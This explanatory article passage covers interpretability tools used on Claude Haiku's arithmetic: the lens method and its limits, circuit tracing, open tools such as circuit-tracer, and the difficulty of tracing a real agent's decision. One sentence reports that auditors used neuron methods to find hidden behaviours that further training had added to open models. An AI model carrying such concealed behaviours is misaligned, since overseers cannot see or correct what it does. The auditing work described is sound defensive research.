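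Anthropic reports that the patterns the lens finds make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and that Claude can describe these patterns better than the rest of that activity. Perhaps Haiku couldn't describe how it added because the two routes it used were outside these patterns, but these experiments were on other questions and don't establish that.

The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that the standard form of the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

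### Who can follow the trace

Tracing a calculation like Haiku's requires the model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Outsiders can trace calculations in some open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list several groups that have rebuilt the method, and a free program called *circuit-tracer* draws the graphs and lets users change features. The program needs a ready-made set of features for the model and supports only small models, such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

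Auditors are the most likely users. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to open models. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it isn't known how well the neuron methods work on companies' private models, though some of the work probably carries over.

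Tracing a real decision would also be much more work than tracing the answer 95. Each graph covers one token of one reply. For the purchasing agent, the engineer would have to pick the right token, probably the supplier's name, and the graph could become very large with 40 items in the prompt. It might lead back to the manager's email, but it wouldn't show why the model attended to that email rather than another.

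A non-specialist can open the interactive graph that Anthropic published for 36 + 59 and see which features lead to 95. But they have to trust that the labels are right, that the researchers didn't leave out anything important when they simplified the graph, and that suppressing the features had the reported effects. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the suppression experiments on Haiku. The non-specialist also has to trust that the version of Haiku they use adds in the same way as the one the researchers studied.
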